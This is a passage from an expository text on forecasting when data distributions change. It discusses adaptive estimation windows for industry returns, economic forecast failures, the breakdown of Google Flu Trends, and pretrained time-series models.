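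In one of their examples, the outcome is a linear function of the input, with a slope that changes by η at each step, plus a fixed wave of height γ. A linear model can't fit the wave, which adds an error of about γ². Its estimation noise is about 1/k, and its error from the changing slope is about kη. A flexible model can fit the wave, but its estimation noise shrinks more slowly, as k^(−2/3). The table gives the results for γ = 0.1, with all constant factors set to 1.

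| Change in slope per step | Linear model: best window | Linear model: error bound | Flexible model: best window | Flexible model: error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.030 | 250 | 0.050 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 4,000 | 0.008 |

When the slope changes quickly, the linear model predicts better even though it does not fit exactly. The bound overstates the error from this kind of drift, because a slope that is off by kη adds only about (kη)² to the squared error. Capponi and colleagues show that no method can improve on the bound if the distribution can change in any way, but for gradual drift the best windows are longer than the bound implies.

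One study compared short and long histories for forecasting the daily returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016, using 129 inputs and data starting in September 1987. Each month it fitted a linear model to the last 64 months, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the same 64 months, and another random forest to the whole history. In several years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, the 64-month forest beat the whole-history forest in at least half of the industries. During the three recessions, the linear model beat the whole-history forest in more than half of the industries.

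The recession result mixes two effects, because the two models differ in complexity as well as in window length. By June 1990 there were only 33 months of data, so the 64-month window covered the whole history, and the linear model did better in the 1990 recession only because it was simpler.

Capponi and colleagues then chose the model and the window together. Their candidates were random forests and three kinds of linear model, fitted to the last 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 months or to all the available months. They held out a fifth of the trading days in each month and compared the candidates on those days, two at a time, in a tournament. For each comparison, they used Han and colleagues' window rule to choose how many past months of held-out days to count.

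The main alternatives picked from the same candidates, but each always judged them on the last 32 months, the last 128 months or all past months. These windows set the data used to choose a model, not to fit it. The table gives the out-of-sample R², which here is the percentage by which the squared errors fell below those from always forecasting a return of zero.

| How the model was chosen | 1990–2016 | June–October 1990 | May–October 2001 | November 2007–June 2009 |
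|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive window | 4.9 | 2.7 | 12.5 | 4.1 |
| Last 32 months | 2.2 | 0.9 | 9.6 | −0.1 |
| Last 128 months | 4.1 | −3.1 | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| All past months | 4.3 | −3.1 | 11.7 | 3.9 |

Over the whole period, the adaptive method's R² was 14 percent higher than the R² of the best fixed window, which used all past months. The 32-month window did worst. In 2001 and during the financial crisis, the two long windows nearly matched the adaptive method and clearly beat the short one.

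In Capponi and colleagues' results, the windows that included the whole of the 1990s did better than the one that began in late 1998, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the decade's bull market was uninformative about the 2001 recession. They argue more convincingly elsewhere in the paper that returns in a crisis are too volatile for a few months of data to show which model is better, and that a long window may include an earlier crisis that resembles the present one more than the calm months just before it do.

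The evidence for short windows comes mainly from the 1990 recession, which lasted five months in the data. During that recession, the 32-month window left out at most the first five months of the record. From July 1990 on, the omitted months included October 1987, when the stock market crashed, so a single unusual month may account for much of the difference between 0.9 and −3.1.

A model that learns two regimes from the whole history did worse than forecasting zero, with an R² of −2.6 for the full period. In 1990 it had to estimate two sets of 129 coefficients from less than three years of data.

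The choice of window mattered less for investors than for the R². Capponi and colleagues calculated monthly Sharpe ratios, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. A portfolio that weighted industries by the size of their forecasts had a ratio of 0.33 with the adaptive method, 0.30 with all past months and 0.24 with the last 32. A simpler portfolio, which bet equal amounts on industries with positive forecasts and against those with negative ones, had a ratio of 0.36 with the adaptive method and 0.35 with each of the three fixed windows. Holding equal amounts of every industry, without forecasts, gave 0.24.

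### The economy

In two books published in 1998 and 1999, the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry sorted economic forecast errors by cause. They concluded that most serious failures come from shifts in the level or trend around which a series moves, and that other changes do much less harm.

An example shows why. Suppose a series keeps a share φ of its deviation from its mean μ at each step, and the forecaster knows both numbers. If the current value is y, the forecast for h steps ahead is

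μ + φ^h × (y − μ).

If the mean has moved to μ* without the forecaster noticing, this forecast is off by (1 − φ^h)(μ* − μ) on average. With φ = 0.9 and a shift of 3, the error is 0.3 one step ahead and about 2 ten steps ahead, always in the same direction. If instead the share changes to φ* and the mean stays the same, the error is (φ*^h − φ^h)(y − μ), which averages zero because y − μ does.

Averaging a long record prolongs the first kind of failure, as it did after the insurer's level shift. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, compares this with a forecast that repeats the last value. That forecast also misses the shift when it happens but adjusts one period later, though it is noisier. If the deviations from the mean are independent with variance σ², its expected squared error is 2σ², whereas that of the old mean is σ² plus the square of the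 shift. The last value is therefore the better forecast after a shift larger than one standard deviation of the noise.

An error-correction model can fail in the same way, because its equilibrium is estimated from past data. In the earlier example, the price of wheat in one port is usually $10 above the price in another, and half of any deviation disappears each week. If a new tariff raises the usual gap to $14, the model will keep forecasting a gap of $12 for the following week while the gap stays at $14.

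In 1996 the American economists James Stock and Mark Watson tested whether economic forecasters should use short windows, as these arguments might suggest. They studied 76 monthly US series from the postwar decades, and all 5,700 relations in which one series helps to forecast another, and found instability in a large share of the relations. They then compared 16 forecasting methods, some of which adapted to change by letting the coefficients drift. The adaptive methods had little success in beating simple models with fixed coefficients, or models refitted each month to all the data so far.

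Part of the reason is probably that a modest bias is small compared with the irreducible noise, and an adaptive method can add as much error through variance as it removes by reducing bias. Stock and Watson's results therefore don't contradict Clements and Hendry, who were explaining rare, large forecast failures rather than errors in an average month.

The newest data are sometimes the least representative. US unemployment rose from 4.4 percent in March 2020 to nearly 15 percent in April, a change about 50 times as large as an ordinary monthly one. Suppose a forecaster uses 30 years of data to regress each month's change on the previous month's. Each input's weight in the estimated slope is proportional to its square, so the April change alone would carry 2,500/(2,500 + 359), or 87 percent, of the total weight.

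Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri proposed a remedy in 2020 for vector autoregressions, models that forecast several economic series from the recent values of all of them. They assumed that the relations between the series stayed the same during the pandemic but the shocks became much larger. The model estimates how much larger the shocks were in March, April and May 2020 and how quickly they faded afterwards. A month whose shocks are 50 times the usual size counts 1/2,500 as much as an ordinary month.

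Leaving out the extreme months of the pandemic gave acceptable estimates of how economic variables are related, but the forecast intervals produced this way in mid-2020 were far too narrow, because a model fitted without those months treats the next month as an ordinary one. The older data were still the best guide to how the economy responds to a shock, but the recent data were needed to estimate how large the next shock might be.

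### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began publishing weekly estimates of the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The CDC publishes the official figures a week or two late, whereas Google could count searches immediately. Its engineers took 50 million search terms and selected the 45 whose frequencies best matched the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007. On data from 2007 and 2008 that they had not used to choose the terms, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

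Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, point out that a correlation does not reveal a constant bias. Forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic and put the peak of the 2012–13 winter season three weeks late. Google rebuilt the model in 2009 with about 160 search terms, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Google revised the model twice more and closed the service in 2015.

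David Lazer and three colleagues proposed two main causes in *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in 2014. First, the engineers had matched 50 million candidate search terms to only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by chance. They had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand, because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The first version was partly detecting winter instead of flu, which would explain why it missed a pandemic that began in spring.

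The second cause was that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in early 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses for searches about symptoms such as a cough. Both changes probably led people to make more searches about flu at the same level of illness, which is concept shift. Lazer and colleagues could not test this explanation directly, because Google had not published the search terms the model used. But they found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. Media alarm may have contributed in 2012–13, but it can't explain errors that lasted for two years.

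The CDC's own recent figures predicted flu levels better than Google Flu Trends did. Lazer and colleagues fitted a model that used the CDC's data with a two-week delay and the usual seasonal pattern. Its average error in the test period was 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. A model that combined both sources had an error of 0.23.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues simply forecast that this week's figure would equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, their average error was 0.20 points, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. A regression on last week's figure did no better. Using the figure from a year earlier gave an error of 0.73, because flu seasons differ so much in size and timing.

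The CDC revises its figures for weeks after first publishing them, so a real-time forecaster has less accurate data than these tests assumed. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used the first published figures, the errors were 0.27 for last week's figure, 0.24 for the regression and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

Repeating last week's figure works well for flu because the level of illness changes from week to week by much more than the measurement error. In Muth's model, almost all the weight then belongs on the newest observation. Castle objects that this makes the rule adaptable but not accurate in general. If cases double every week, as they may early in an epidemic, last week's figure is always half of this week's. Castle also cites work showing that seasons and holidays matter greatly for flu forecasts, and a forecaster can learn about these only from several years of data.

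The search data were useful once forecasters used recent observations to correct the estimated link between searches and flu. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, estimated each week's flu level from January 2010 to September 2013, refitting their models every week to a short window of recent data. The table gives the median absolute error in percentage points.

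| Estimation window | CDC figures only | CDC figures and Google Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.137 | 0.082 |
| 8 weeks | 0.094 | 0.069 |
| 16 weeks | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| 32 weeks | 0.095 | 0.067 |

Adding Google's estimates cut the average error by 53 percent with a four-week window and by 16 percent with a 32-week window. The gain was larger with four weeks mostly because the model without Google's estimates did poorly, as four weeks are too few to fit a model to the CDC's figures. Beyond eight weeks, a longer window made little difference.

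Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected Google's estimates with a random forest that used the last few weeks of both series. They refitted it every week to all data since autumn 2009. This reduced the mean squared error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13, the season when Google's estimates failed worst. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first published figures, which came out six days later. In most regions they also improved forecasts of flu up to four weeks ahead.

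The history since 2009 included the winters in which the link between searches and flu held and the winter in which it broke down. This record did no harm, and even helped, because the inputs included the latest flu levels. Google's original model lacked this input, so when searches per case of flu went up, nothing brought its estimates back down.

### Many series instead of long ones

If old data are out of date, a forecaster might replace them with recent data on many similar series. In 2019 the economist Patrick Bajari and three colleagues studied Amazon's weekly sales forecasts, which covered a large number of products, many with several years of data. In theory the forecast error should shrink roughly as 1/√N + 1/√T, where N is the number of products in a line of merchandise and T is the number of weeks on sale.

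Bajari and colleagues found that forecasts for a product improved as its own history grew, with diminishing returns. The number of products in a line made almost no difference, with a few exceptions. The formula may partly explain this. With 10,000 products and 100 weeks, the two terms, 1/√N and 1/√T, are 0.01 and 0.10. Four times as many products would reduce their sum from 0.110 to 0.105, while four times as many weeks would reduce it to 0.060. Amazon's forecasts also improved over the years for products with the same N and T, which the researchers attributed to better models and technology.

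Pretrained time-series models, such as Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM, take breadth much further. Developers train a large neural network on thousands or millions of series from many fields. A user then gives it the recent history of a new series and gets a forecast without further fitting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares three such models with statistical methods and other neural networks on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark. All three had lower average errors than all the methods they were compared with.

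Some of this success might come from memorization. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) warns that public training collections contain exact copies of standard benchmark series, so a model may have seen the answers. But memorization can't explain all of it. Sprangers and colleagues describe two recent projects, SarSim0 and TempoPFN, that trained models only on simulated series. On GIFT-Eval, the SarSim0 models beat an automatic statistical method and several pretrained models, and TempoPFN beat most models trained on real data. These networks must have learned something general about how to extend a series.

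The average error can also hide failures when a process changes. *Severe but Harmless* cites a test on traffic speeds in which the average error was 3 miles per hour overall but close to 11 when traffic moved from one state to another. It also cites a test in which pretrained models failed on cloud computing workloads. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) summarizes benchmarks in which pretrained models were competitive but did not beat carefully tuned single-task models, and did worse than statistical methods on irregular series.

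Data from many series helps only if those series resemble the one being forecast. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found in experiments that the accuracy of pretrained models depended heavily on how well the statistical properties of the training data matched those of the new series. This is the same selection bias as in the vaccination surveys, but with an unrepresentative sample of series instead of people.

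Sprangers and colleagues measured how much real history it takes to outweigh the breadth of simulated data. They trained a small network on simulated series alone and compared it with the same network trained only on real M4 series, cut to various lengths.

| Series | Shortest history | Error of the simulation-trained network, shortest history | Error with full history | Length at which the two were equal |
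|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 16 | 32.5% lower | 7.3% higher | 84 |
| Monthly | 36 | 26.1% lower | 8.9% higher | 172 |
| Weekly | 104 | 6.5% lower | 17.2% higher | 220 |
| Daily | 28 | 34.1% lower | 17.4% higher | 317 |

A network trained on other series was better while the real series were short, and worse once they reached between 84 and 317 observations. For quarterly data, 84 observations take 21 years to collect, while 317 daily observations take less than a year. Training the network further on the real series, for a fixed 300 steps, increased its error by 26 to 45 percent at the shortest quarterly, monthly and daily histories. At full history, the same training reduced its error by 9 to 13 percent for every kind of series except hourly.

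For hourly series the simulation-trained network did worse at every length, mostly because few of the simulated series had the daily cycle that dominates real hourly data. Adding such cycles to the simulations reduced the error by 43 to 63 percent. All these networks had fewer than 200,000 parameters, compared with Chronos-2's 120 million, and a statistical method such as AutoETS beat them in nine out of ten comparisons. The exact crossing points are therefore a poor guide to the largest models, which can also use thousands of past observations at once.

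Data on many series can improve estimates of features they share, including how often they change. With 40 years of data on one insurer, the estimated 10 percent yearly chance that its claim rate would switch had a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If 100 insurers in separate markets have rates that switch independently with the same probability, their records together contain about 400 switches, and the standard error falls to about 0.5 points. But data on the other 99 don't show whether the first insurer's rate has switched this year, so the forecaster still needs that insurer's own recent claims.

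Adding more series helps least when a change hits all of them at once. If the errors of N forecasts have a pairwise correlation of c, they count as only N/(1 + (N − 1)c) independent ones. Capponi and colleagues note that the correlations between industries rose toward 1 during the financial crisis. At a correlation of 0.6, their 17 industries would count as 1.6 independent ones, and at 0.9 as 1.1. An investor in late 2008 could learn about such a crisis only from earlier ones, and the study's data, which began in September 1987, contained very few.
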